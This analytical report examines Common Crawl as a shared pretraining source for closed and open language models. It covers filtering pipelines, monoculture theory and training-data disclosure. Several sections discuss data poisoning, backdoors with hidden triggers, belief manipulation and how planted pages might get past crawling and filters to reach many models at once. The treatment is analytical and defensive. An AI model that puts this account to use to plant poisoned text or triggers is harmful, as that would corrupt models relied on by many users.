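# Shared web training data as a common point of failure for closed and open AI models

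## Common Crawl, pretraining and common-mode failure

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of text, most of it from the public web. Many developers, including direct competitors, get their web text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a small nonprofit publishes, or from datasets that others have filtered out of it. Two models trained on the same text may share a weakness even if they come from rival companies and have different licences and safety training. Someone who got false or malicious text into the archive might then affect many models at once, and an unintended slant in the archive could do the same.

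### Pretraining, post-training and what developers publish

In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a corpus that now runs to trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), adjusting the model's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that this usually takes only one or a few passes over the text. The result is a base model, which continues a passage fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions or refuse requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example instructions and answers, then on human judgements about which answers are better, and they add safety training. Web text influences the model mostly during pretraining, so the damage that bad web text can do depends partly on how much of that influence post-training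 overwrites.

A model's trained parameters are also called its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model through a service, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The training data for open-weight models is usually not public. Penedo and colleagues give Llama 3 and Mixtral as examples of models with public weights and unpublished corpora, and say that developers often guard their curation methods as trade secrets. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sorted ten models of about seven or eight billion parameters by whether their weights and data were open. Seven had open weights and closed data (Llama 2, Llama 3, DeepSeek, Mistral, Qwen 2, Gemma and Phi-3), and only Falcon, OLMo and MAP-Neo had open data as well.

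An open-data model is one whose developer publishes the corpus and the curation pipeline (the steps that turn raw pages into training text) along with the weights. For questions about data, an open-weight model with a secret corpus is much closer to a closed model than to an open-data one, because outsiders can experiment on its weights but cannot search its corpus for a given page.

### What Common Crawl collects

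Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after he left Google worried that the data it had accumulated would make it a "monopoly of innovation". Common Crawl says its archive, which goes back to 2008, holds more than 10 petabytes. It adds a new crawl about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages. Its list of releases gives 2.14 billion pages for the August 2026 crawl. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts, including 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

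Large as this is, it is a sample of the web, and the way Common Crawl draws the sample matters. The best account comes from Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, who interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer in mid-2023. At that time their database held 25 billion known addresses, far more than one crawl could fetch. To choose among them, Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a domain from the rest of the web. For a domain x it is

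H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), summed over every other domain y,

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, and a domain two steps away adds a half. A site with three direct linkers and four more domains at two steps, and nothing else leading to it, would score 5. Higher-scoring domains are more likely to get into a crawl and have more of their pages fetched. Common Crawl then raises the priority of addresses that are new or that it has not visited for a while. Even so, about half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared before, Baack found, partly because sites such as Wikipedia always rank high.

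Common Crawl also misses some pages because its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what automated visitors may fetch. Facebook and the New York Times both use this file to keep CCBot off most or all of their pages. In a thread on the project's mailing list, *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions* (Nayak and Lindahl, 2025), Lindahl explains that CCBot never logs in or sends cookies. It can still collect a paywalled article if the paywall depends on a script in the reader's browser and the site has not blocked the crawler.

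Apart from spam, Common Crawl removes very little because of its content. Its director told Baack that a researcher measuring the prevalence of hate speech needs the hate speech to be there, and that sorting the material is up to the people who use it. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) points out that developers therefore train on a derived corpus, a version of the archive that they or someone else filtered, rather than on the archive itself.

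### From web page to training text

Suppose a local newspaper publishes an article about a bridge repair. The web page also contains a menu, an advertisement and a dozen reader comments.

CCBot stores the HTML that the server returns, in an archive format called WARC, and does not run JavaScript. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects third-party material. Advertising networks insert advertisements with JavaScript, so the stored page contains an empty placeholder where the advertisement would be. Comments are generally plain text in the HTML, so they are archived with the article. A crawler that opens pages in a real browser would capture the advertisement too, which is one way a company with its own crawler can get different text from the same web.

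Next, the dataset builder has to extract readable text from the HTML. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, known as WET, but it retains a lot of menu text and other boilerplate. Penedo and colleagues instead extracted text from the HTML with a tool called trafilatura. Li and colleagues used resiliparse, which gave similar results and ran eight times faster. In their tests, either tool beat the WET files by at least 2.5 points on an average of 22 benchmark tasks, a large effect for a routine step. Extraction will probably remove the newspaper's menu, but whether it removes the comments depends on the tool and the page layout.

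The next step is to filter pages by language. FineWeb, a corpus built by Penedo and colleagues at the company Hugging Face, uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that a page is in English and drops pages that score below 0.65.

Quality filters come in two broad types. Some are hand-written rules that count features of the text. FineWeb, for example, discards a document if 12 percent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 percent of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. A short article followed by many one-line comments could fail that last rule. To choose these rules, Penedo and colleagues compared more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl, derived 16 candidate rules from the differences, trained small models on the filtered data and kept the three rules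 that helped most.

Other filters are trained classifiers, and a fairly small set of examples can determine which part of the web they keep. Li and colleagues trained one on about 400,000 documents, then kept the 10 percent of web documents that it scored highest. Half of the training documents were random web pages. The other half were examples of good text, drawn from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts in a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. When they used Wikipedia as the example of good text instead, the language model trained on the filtered data scored 35.7 on their main measure, compared with 41.0 for the original filter.

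Deduplication removes copies. If the bridge story came from a news agency and forty sites ran it, the builder wants one version. FineWeb uses a method called MinHash, which computes a set of fingerprints from each document's five-word sequences, such that two documents with overlap s agree on any given fingerprint with probability s. FineWeb takes 112 fingerprints in 14 groups of eight, and two documents count as duplicates if all eight agree in at least one group. The probability of a match is therefore

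1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

which is about 5 percent at an overlap of 0.5, 77 percent at 0.75 and more than 99.9 percent at 0.9.

Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 crawls together. This removed as much as 90 percent of the oldest crawls and barely improved the models trained on the data. In one old crawl they examined, the text they had kept was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. They then deduplicated each crawl separately instead, so a page that stays online for years can appear in FineWeb once for each crawl that fetched it.

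Finally, the developer mixes the web text with other sources and trains the model. A common mixture, from the first Llama model, is 67 percent Common Crawl and 33 percent Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from the Stack Exchange forums. Li and colleagues found that adding these other sources improved models trained on weaker web corpora but slightly hurt models trained on their own, which suggests that good filtering can partly replace hand-picked sources. They trained their largest model on 2.6 trillion tokens, of which the bridge article, if it passed the earlier steps, would make up perhaps a thousand.

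### C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma

Four derived corpora come up often. Google made C4 in 2019 for its T5 models. Hugging Face released FineWeb in 2024. DCLM is a project by Li and colleagues, a consortium of universities and companies. Its raw pool holds 240 trillion tokens, and its finished training set, DCLM-Baseline, keeps under 2 percent of them. The Allen Institute for AI made Dolma and uses it for its OLMo models. The table draws on work by Penedo and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, and it describes the first version of Dolma.

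| Corpus | Web source | Text extraction | Quality filtering | Deduplication | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | One crawl from 2019 | WET files | Rules: keep lines with end punctuation, drop short lines and pages with words from a "bad words" list | Three-line windows | About 0.17 trillion |
| FineWeb | 96 crawls | trafilatura | Rules from earlier corpora, plus three new ones | MinHash, each crawl separately | 15 trillion |
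| DCLM-Baseline | All crawls before 2023 | resiliparse | Rules, then a classifier that keeps the top 10 percent | Bloom filter (a compact record of text already seen) | 3.8 trillion |
| Dolma | Common Crawl, plus sources such as Wikipedia | WET files | Rules, plus rules and classifiers for toxic text | Bloom filter on addresses, documents and paragraphs | About 3 trillion |

The Allen Institute has since changed its data processing. Dolma 3, the version that Graf and colleagues studied, uses resiliparse and a quality classifier whose threshold varies by page topic.

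Because of these differences, a page that gets into one corpus may well be missing from another. But the pipelines also borrow rules from each other. FineWeb uses most of C4's rules, along with others from Google DeepMind's MassiveText and from RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models. Dolma also borrows from MassiveText and C4, and DCLM starts from RefinedWeb's rules. A blind spot in a popular rule can therefore affect several corpora, even when their builders start from different crawls.

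The filter can even come from another company's model. To make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller educational version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 to score 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a classifier to imitate the scores. Anyone who trains on FineWeb-Edu is therefore using pages selected indirectly by Llama 3's scores. Two developers can thus share part of a data recipe (the source dataset and the choices about filtering, deduplication and mixing) without having agreed to do so.

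### Planted text and bias that nobody planted

Data poisoning means placing text where developers will use it for training, in order to change the resulting model. One aim is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model might answer normally until it sees a certain phrase and then produce gibberish. Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to discover the backdoor. Another aim is belief manipulation, in which the attacker wants the model to favour a claim or product without any trigger. Graf and colleagues tested this with invented preferences, such as one for Boeing over Airbus.

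The inclusion rate is the probability that an attempted insertion ends up in the final training corpus after crawling, extraction and all the filters. The poison rate is the share of training tokens that comes from planted text. With enough attempts, an attack with a low inclusion rate could still reach a meaningful poison rate, while a single insertion that was certain to be included would barely raise the poison rate of a corpus with trillions of tokens.

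Many of the flaws that models could share can arise without an attacker. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) reports that English makes up roughly 41 percent of a recent crawl. The ranking by links also favours sites that are already well connected. Penedo and colleagues found that words such as "man" and "christian" were overrepresented in FineWeb and that words for religions tended to occur near words about dating, although they judged the biases across gender, religion and age not to be strong. Filters add further biases. Baack cites research showing that C4's list of bad words, meant mainly to catch pornography, also removed harmless pages from LGBTQIA+ communities. This unintended removal affected every model trained on C4.

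Unlike a bias in the data, an attacker can adapt to a new filter. But an attack usually consists of particular documents, which a developer could in principle find and delete. Developers can't correct the underrepresentation of a language this way, because no particular documents cause it.

There is also a grey area between the two. Burns, who works for Common Crawl, wrote his guide for search marketers who want their clients' pages to reach AI systems. He tells them, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." A company that follows this advice is hardly an attacker, but it is trying to influence what models learn, and a propagandist could use the same advice.

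### Common-mode failure

In reliability engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when a single cause makes several systems fail that were supposed to be independent. For example, a plant may have two cooling pumps so that one can take over from the other, but if both are in the same basement, one flood stops both.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" for the case in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They compare this concern about software to one in farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a whole region's crop if every field has the same variety. Others also apply the term to models with shared components, such as training data.

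Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, using either a private assessment or a more accurate ranking that both can buy. If both buy it, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the list and loses the benefit of an independent assessment. Under two conditions on how the rankings err, they prove that there is always some level of accuracy, higher than that of the private assessments, at which each firm does best to buy the ranking, yet both would be better off if neither did. Two models with overlapping training data are less closely linked than two firms using one ranking, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but it does show that independence can be worth something even without a disaster.

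For the dramatic case, engineers use a simple calculation called the beta-factor model. Suppose each of two systems fails with probability p, and a fraction b of those failures comes from a cause that strikes both. Each system's failures then divide into a shared part, bp, and an independent part, (1 − b)p. Both systems fail if the shared cause occurs, or if each happens to fail on its own:

P(both fail) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)².

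The sum is approximate because it ignores the small chance that both routes occur at once. With p = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the shared term is 0.001 and the independent term is 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011. If the two systems were fully independent, the figure would be 0.0001, so a shared cause behind a tenth of failures makes a double failure about eleven times as likely.

The shared cause also matters more as each system improves. For small p, a double failure is roughly b/p times as likely as independence would suggest, so if p falls to 0.001 while b stays at 0.1, it is about a hundred times as likely. Adding a third system doesn't help much, because it shrinks the independent term to almost nothing but leaves the shared term unchanged. For someone who checks one company's model against another's and trusts the answer when they agree, b may matter more than the accuracy of either model.

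No one has measured b for language models. A model rarely fails as cleanly as a pump, so any estimate would depend on what counts as a failure: a wrong answer, a slanted recommendation or a hidden backdoor. It is also hard to attribute failures to a shared cause. Researchers can measure error agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but models may also agree because a question is badly worded or one wrong answer is especially plausible. The amount of text that two corpora have in common doesn't determine b either. Two models could share nine tenths of their training text and still owe most of their failures to post-training, which they do not share. Models with only one small dataset in common could fail together if someone had poisoned it.

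## Four positions on release policy and monoculture

Writers on monoculture disagree about whether it matters how developers release their models. Some think that open weights make AI systems more varied. Many buyers seem to assume that using several vendors gives them enough variety. Others think that shared training data links models together whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and a few doubt that monoculture does much harm. They don't always mean the same thing by "monoculture", which can refer to many products running on one model, many models trained on one corpus, or many employers using one ranking, and what is true of one may not be true of the others.

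### Open weights as a source of variety

Suppose ten companies build customer-service assistants on the same closed model. If someone finds an input that makes the model misbehave, all ten assistants may misbehave. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) compares this dependence to the Meltdown and Spectre attacks of 2018, which created a huge security problem because so many computers relied on Intel and ARM processors.

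Their remedy is customisation. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on their own data, prune parts of it or change its numerical precision, whereas the developer of a closed model decides which of these changes to allow. If the ten companies each adapted an open model differently, their assistants might differ enough that fewer failures would affect all of them. Kapoor and colleagues write only that open models "may yield more diverse downstream model behavior". They also point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it will refuse to do, while companies that build on an open model can set different limits.

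The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, reached a similar view in its 2024 report on open weights. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, the report's chapter on markets, relies on a simpler mechanism. NTIA expected open weights to give other businesses more models to choose from and build on, but doubted that they would change competition among the most advanced models. The chapter cites a comment from the venture capital firm a16z, which argued that reliance on a few closed models creates systemic risk because a compromise of those models would have widespread effects.

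NTIA cautions that an open model could also create a monoculture if enough companies adopted it. The cost of training makes this fairly plausible. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, worth about $6 million at early 2024 prices, so most companies will adapt someone else's model rather than train one. NTIA also warns that open weights could make the market look more diverse than it is, since a few companies would still control most of the computing power and skilled staff. Training data could likewise look more diverse than it is, because ten differently adapted models may all descend from one pretraining run.

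The case for open weights therefore seems strongest for failures that come from post-training, such as an odd refusal policy, or from dependence on one company's service. It is weaker for failures that come from pretraining, because every adapted version starts from the same parameters. Fine-tuning might overwrite an inherited flaw, but assistants that behave differently may still share it. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that open weights solve this problem, and they note that publishing weights does not guarantee transparency about training data.

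### Several vendors as protection

A buyer might reply that the market is already diverse enough. Rival companies keep their data and filters private, and each does its own post-training. Two companies that start from Common Crawl could still end up with quite different corpora, because a pipeline such as DCLM's discards more than 98 percent of its raw text. Closed-model developers also have records of how people use their products, which open-model developers generally lack.

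If all this makes the companies' data independent, using a second vendor gives a lot of protection. Suppose a planted page has a one in ten chance of getting past each company's filters. If the filters are independent, it has a one in a hundred chance of getting past both. If both companies borrowed the same rules, that chance could be close to one in ten.

This independence claim is mostly a background assumption that nobody seems to have defended at length. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* as the assumption that diversity in training data, architecture and providers makes models less homogeneous. For example, many researchers use one model to grade another's answers, so that no model grades its own work. This helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

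People who advise companies to use several vendors usually give other reasons. Waehner (2026), in *Why Enterprises Need a Multi-Model AI Strategy*, an industry blog post, lists availability, cost, compliance, sovereignty and performance fit. For availability, he cites Ookla's analysis of US outage reports for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, which found six days of serious disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. A second vendor is a sensible precaution against outages, which have little to do with shared training data, but that is no reason to expect the two vendors' models to make different mistakes.

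There are also signs that different models often make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, cites a test in which a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is. A second vendor may still help, since Kim and colleagues found somewhat more agreement between models from the same company, but these results make it hard to treat separate ownership as evidence of independence.

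### Shared data under either kind of release

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change them. If two models have learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, neither publishing their weights nor keeping them private will remove it. This is the simplest reason to doubt that a release policy can make models independent of each other.

The more general idea comes from Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*. Kleinberg and Raghavan had defined monoculture as reliance on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues widened this to include systems that people built in similar ways, and proposed the component-sharing hypothesis: if decision-makers' systems share components such as training data or an underlying model, they will tend to fail the same individuals or groups. To measure this for k systems, they use the ratio

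H = P(all k systems fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k),

where f₁ is the failure rate of system 1, and so on. The denominator is the rate of joint failure that we would expect if the systems failed independently. For example, if two hiring systems each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants, independence predicts that both will reject 1 percent. If they both reject 4 percent, H is 4. In the earlier example of two systems with a shared cause behind a tenth of their failures, H was about 11.

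Bommasani and colleagues tested the hypothesis and found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, although sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. The hypothesis concerns how people build systems and doesn't mention licences. If it holds for language models, a closed model and an open-weight model trained on the same crawl should share more failures than two similar models trained on different text. The hypothesis doesn't specify how many more, and the difference could be too small to matter.

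Others have since taken up the idea. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explicitly includes the case where different parties train models on the same data. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warns that widespread use of common AI models and data sources could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, lists similar training data as a source of market correlation and puts model poisoning under a separate heading, cyber vulnerabilities. The two risks may overlap, since poisoned text in a shared corpus would be an example of both.

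In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to attacks on finished models. They worry that models that look different share weaknesses, and they measure this by the smallest number of distinct attacks that would compromise a chosen fraction of a group, divided by the number of models in the group. When that fraction is the whole group, ten models score 0.1 if one attack works on all of them and 1 if each requires its own attack. A group may be vulnerable even if no single attack works on every model in it, because an attacker doesn't need one that does.

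Shared web data may not be the only cause of shared flaws. Besides overlapping pretraining data, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point to similar architectures, similar post-training and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. A developer with an entirely private web corpus could still pick up flaws from another company's model through distillation. Someone who thinks that release policy can't make models independent might therefore be right, but wrong about which shared component matters most.

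This contradicts the case for open weights less directly than it may seem. Kapoor and colleagues are mainly concerned with many applications depending on one model, whereas the data argument is about many models depending on one corpus. Open weights could reduce the first kind of dependence without affecting the second.

### The case that monoculture does less harm than people fear

Even if models do share their failures, how much harm this does is a separate question. The best-known argument that monoculture can do harm in ordinary conditions is the theorem about two hiring firms, in which both firms buy the shared ranking and end up worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this outcome to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver picks the route that is fastest for them.

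Their proof also explains where the loss comes from. Suppose the shared ranking is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it doesn't mind whether it uses it too. Write H₁ for the expected value of a first hire made with a private ranking, and H₂ for that of a second hire made with a private ranking. H₂ depends on which ranking the rival used to hire first. At this level of accuracy, we have

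total value if both share = H₁ + H₂(after a shared ranking) < H₁ + H₂(after a private ranking) = total value if neither shares.

The first equality holds because the firm is indifferent. The inequality holds because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate for the second firm. If the shared ranking becomes slightly more accurate, each firm will strictly prefer it, but the total will still be lower than if neither used it. This loss requires no shock, and Kleinberg and Raghavan treat it as separate from the risk that one unexpected event makes everyone's algorithm fail.

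Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They consider an extreme case in which every firm uses the same hiring algorithm, and argue that if this is fairly harmless, milder forms of monoculture probably are too.

They first answer the objection that monoculture shuts some people out of every job. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, 10 people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Someone the first firm passes over may be the next firm's top choice. Even with 90 different algorithms, a candidate whom all of them rank second gets no job if each firm's first choice is someone different. With two firms and three candidates, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, so the chance is a third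 either way.

Monoculture might still exclude different people, and in particular a whole social group. Hedden and Raghavan think this depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm is sure to exclude a whole group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all the decisions come from one algorithm.

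When every firm uses the same algorithm, candidates have a stronger reason to learn its quirks, because a trick that works at one firm works at all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that candidates could also game one firm's algorithm when firms use different ones, and that averaging the scores of many algorithms would make tricks less effective.

They take the objection from lost information more seriously. Independent algorithms bring more evidence to bear than a single one does, which is why Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms can do better with private rankings. Hedden and Raghavan have three replies:

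- Real algorithms don't make independent errors, partly because developers train them on overlapping datasets, so the advantage of using several is smaller than the models suggest.
- Firms that can choose freely will look for new information when it pays. In a generalisation of a later model by Kleinberg and others, this keeps total welfare to at least half of the best possible level.
- A monoculture could use an ensemble, meaning one algorithm that combines all the others. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an average of many noisy scores made the best hires. Firms with separate scores came close behind, and firms that shared a single noisy score did worst.

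The objection they find most compelling is that monoculture discourages exploration. If everyone relies on the same record of past results, a good option with an unlucky start may never get another chance. They use a simple model in which each person picks whichever of two options has the better record so far, and prove that a society with one shared record is eventually more likely to misidentify the better option than a society with several separate records. They expect the practical effect to be smaller because large platforms already experiment, some people ignore recommendations, and firms can't all hire the same person, so they have to try others. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, though they concede that building a good ensemble may not be feasible.

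There is also some doubt about how much monoculture exists. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that much of the apparent excess agreement between language models disappeared after adjusting for question difficulty. But they also found that when all the models in a sample are alike, this adjustment can count their shared errors as question difficulty. Jo and colleagues can't yet tell whether question difficulty or similarity between models explains the agreement in the main dataset they examined.

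### Whether the defence covers deliberate attacks

Hedden and Raghavan's argument about exclusion seems right when the number of jobs is fixed. They extend it to lending because lenders have roughly a fixed amount to lend. This is reasonable in normal times, but in a crisis lenders can all cut back at once, and then more people go without loans. The FSB's worry about correlated lending concerns that sort of event. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

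A poisoning attack is even further from Hedden and Raghavan's model, in which a fixed number of jobs keeps exclusion constant. One assistant repeating a planted falsehood doesn't stop others from repeating it, so ten assistants can all be wrong at the same time. Hedden and Raghavan note that awards shows such as the Oscars and the BAFTAs could likewise all give their best actor award to the same person, and that strict monoculture probably would exclude more people in such cases.

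An ensemble doesn't help much either if the flaw is in data that all its members share. Suppose algorithm i gives a candidate of true quality v the score v + c + eᵢ, where c is an error common to all the algorithms and eᵢ is its own independent error. The average of n scores is then

v + c + (e₁ + … + e_n)/n.

Averaging 25 algorithms whose independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces that part of the error to 0.1, but doesn't change c, the error they share. Averaging also protects against an attacker who can influence only one of the 25, because it divides the effect by 25. Their reply about gaming therefore applies to a job applicant who has learned one algorithm's quirks, but not to someone who has altered a source from which all the algorithms learned.

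Market forces may also be less useful. A firm has a reason to leave a shared ranking if it can see that the ranking overlooks good candidates. A backdoor causes no visible losses until someone uses the trigger, so a company gains nothing before then by avoiding the affected model. Competition might reward protection against known weaknesses, but it is hard to see how it would reward protection against unnoticed ones.

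Hedden and Raghavan could fairly answer all of this by saying they were writing about hiring. They don't discuss deliberate attacks, apart from a footnote mentioning the use of the farming analogy in computer security. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem doesn't cover attacks either, since it assumes nobody is tampering with the ranking. So the two papers leave open how much damage an attack through shared data would do. Their point about correlated errors even supports the people who worry about shared data. If overlapping datasets mean that separate algorithms were never very independent, a buyer who wants protection from monoculture may find it hard to get.

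### The facts in dispute

Most of the remaining disagreement comes down to five questions.

- How much text do closed and open models have in common? If the overlap is small after filtering, several vendors may offer real protection. If it is large, separate ownership won't count for much.
- Can planted text get into several corpora? A campaign would have to survive different crawls, extraction tools and filters. A page that enters only one corpus can't affect many models directly, although it might still reach some of them through distillation.
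- Does the text change the trained model, and does the change last? The case for open weights is much stronger if ordinary customisation removes inherited flaws than if it only changes the way an assistant talks.
- When models give the same wrong answer, is shared data the reason? Difficult questions, similar architectures and distillation could also produce agreement, and new data would do little about those.
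- After someone discovers a flaw, who remains exposed and who can repair it? A developer can update a closed model for everyone who uses its service. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies that people have downloaded, but those people can test and modify them without waiting for the developer.

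## How much training data closed and open models share

Two models can share web text because their developers used the same derived corpus, filtered the same archive separately, or crawled the same websites. A flaw spreads most easily through a shared corpus and least easily when only the websites are the same. Evidence of this overlap is much better for open-data models than for closed ones, whose developers publish little more than short statements about their data.

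### Three degrees of sharing

If two developers both train on DCLM-Baseline, any page in it, however obscure, can influence both models. Planted documents that give one model a backdoor may well give the other the same backdoor. Both models also inherit the mistakes of the corpus's filter, as models trained on C4 inherited the mistakes of its list of bad words.

If two developers both start from Common Crawl but filter it themselves, a planted page reaches both models only if it is in the crawls each developer used and gets past both filters. A mistake in one developer's filter doesn't affect the other unless they borrowed the same rules. Gaps in the archive still affect both. For example, neither gets articles from newspapers that block CCBot unless it has another source.

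If two developers each run their own crawler, neither depends on Common Crawl's ranking of sites or its crawl dates, and a single page is less likely to reach both. But crawlers can only collect what people have published. If thousands of sites repeat a false claim, or hardly anyone writes about a subject, both developers' data will probably be distorted in the same way. A bias that nobody planted can therefore spread without any shared file, whereas a small poisoning attack probably depends more on a shared corpus or archive.

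### From GPT-3 to 2023

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) combined a very large amount of filtered web text with digitised sources such as books. *Common Corpus* (2025), a paper about a collection of openly licensed text, calls this a standard pipeline for nearly all later language models. According to Baack, Common Crawl supplied more than 80 percent of GPT-3's tokens. Meta took at least two thirds of the data for its first Llama model (2023) from two differently filtered versions of Common Crawl, because it found this variety improved performance.

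For the 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, Baack reviewed the papers on 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023, excluding models adapted from existing ones. At least 30 of them (64 percent) were trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl. The true figure may be higher, since the developers of some of the best-known models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, had disclosed nothing about their training data.

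Most developers used filtered versions of the archive that others had published, such as C4 or Pile-CC, which the research group EleutherAI made for a dataset called the Pile. Much of the overlap in training data in those years therefore came from different models learning from the same files.

Developers also had a reason to use the same training data as everyone else. BigScience, an international project that built an open model in 2021 and 2022, included filtered Common Crawl text because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. This suggests that using different data has a drawback even for a developer with the resources to collect it, because it becomes harder to tell whether a new model is better or was just trained on different text.

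Baack's count shows how many models used Common Crawl, but not how much text any two of them shared. A model that took a tenth of its tokens from the archive counts the same as GPT-3. The sample also predates FineWeb and DCLM.

### Open-data corpora today

The newer open corpora depend on Common Crawl at least as heavily. Graf and colleagues report that it supplied 100 percent of the documents in FineWeb and DCLM, and 97 percent of the pool of documents available for Dolma 3, the training corpus for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models.

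The 97 percent comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), which counts 9.67 billion Common Crawl documents in a pool of 9.97 billion. The share of tokens is lower, mainly because web pages tend to be much shorter than scientific papers. Common Crawl makes up 87 percent of the pool's tokens and 76 percent of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the final training mix. Academic PDFs, which the institute collected with its own crawler, make up 14 percent of the mix, and code about 7 percent. Another 2.6 percent is FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages that also comes from Common Crawl, which brings the archive's total share of the mix to nearly 79 percent. The document count better indicates how many places an attacker could put something, while the token count better indicates how much of the training depends on the archive.

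Dolma 3 shares more with DCLM than the web archive they both draw on. The Olmo team used the extracted text from DCLM's raw pool for pages where it was available. They followed DCLM's filtering rules with minor changes, and trained their quality classifier partly on the same kinds of good examples, with pages from DCLM's version of RefinedWeb as the bad ones. However, Dolma 3 uses crawls up to the end of 2024, while DCLM stops before 2023, and the Olmo team added chatbot conversations to the good examples. Even so, a page that DCLM's classifier scores too highly will probably also score well with Dolma 3's classifier.

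The previous generation of models shared the same derived corpus. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that 3.71 trillion of OLMo 2's roughly 3.9 trillion pretraining tokens, or about 95 percent, came from DCLM-Baseline. An earlier model, OLMoE, used exactly the same pretraining data. Anything harmful in DCLM-Baseline would have reached both models, and any others trained on it.

### What developers of closed models disclose

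Companies' documentation for closed models is usually vague about training data. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, lists "publicly available datasets that are readily downloadable", along with crawled, licensed, user and synthetic data. Common Crawl would fit the quoted phrase, but so would thousands of other datasets. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes the company's own crawler, ClaudeBot, but is similarly vague about third-party datasets, which it says the company buys or which "are made openly available".

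California's AB 2013, one of two laws that now require developers to disclose more, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to post "a high-level summary" of their training data, according to the text in the legislation database AGORA. The business news site PYMNTS points out that the law doesn't define how much detail is enough. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists "publicly available data", data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Anthropic's document has more structure, but *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, found that neither company identified specific datasets.

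Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act goes further and requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary will list all large publicly available datasets. PYMNTS reports that providers must also list the top 10 percent of the domain names they scraped, by amount of data, or the top 5 percent if they are small companies.

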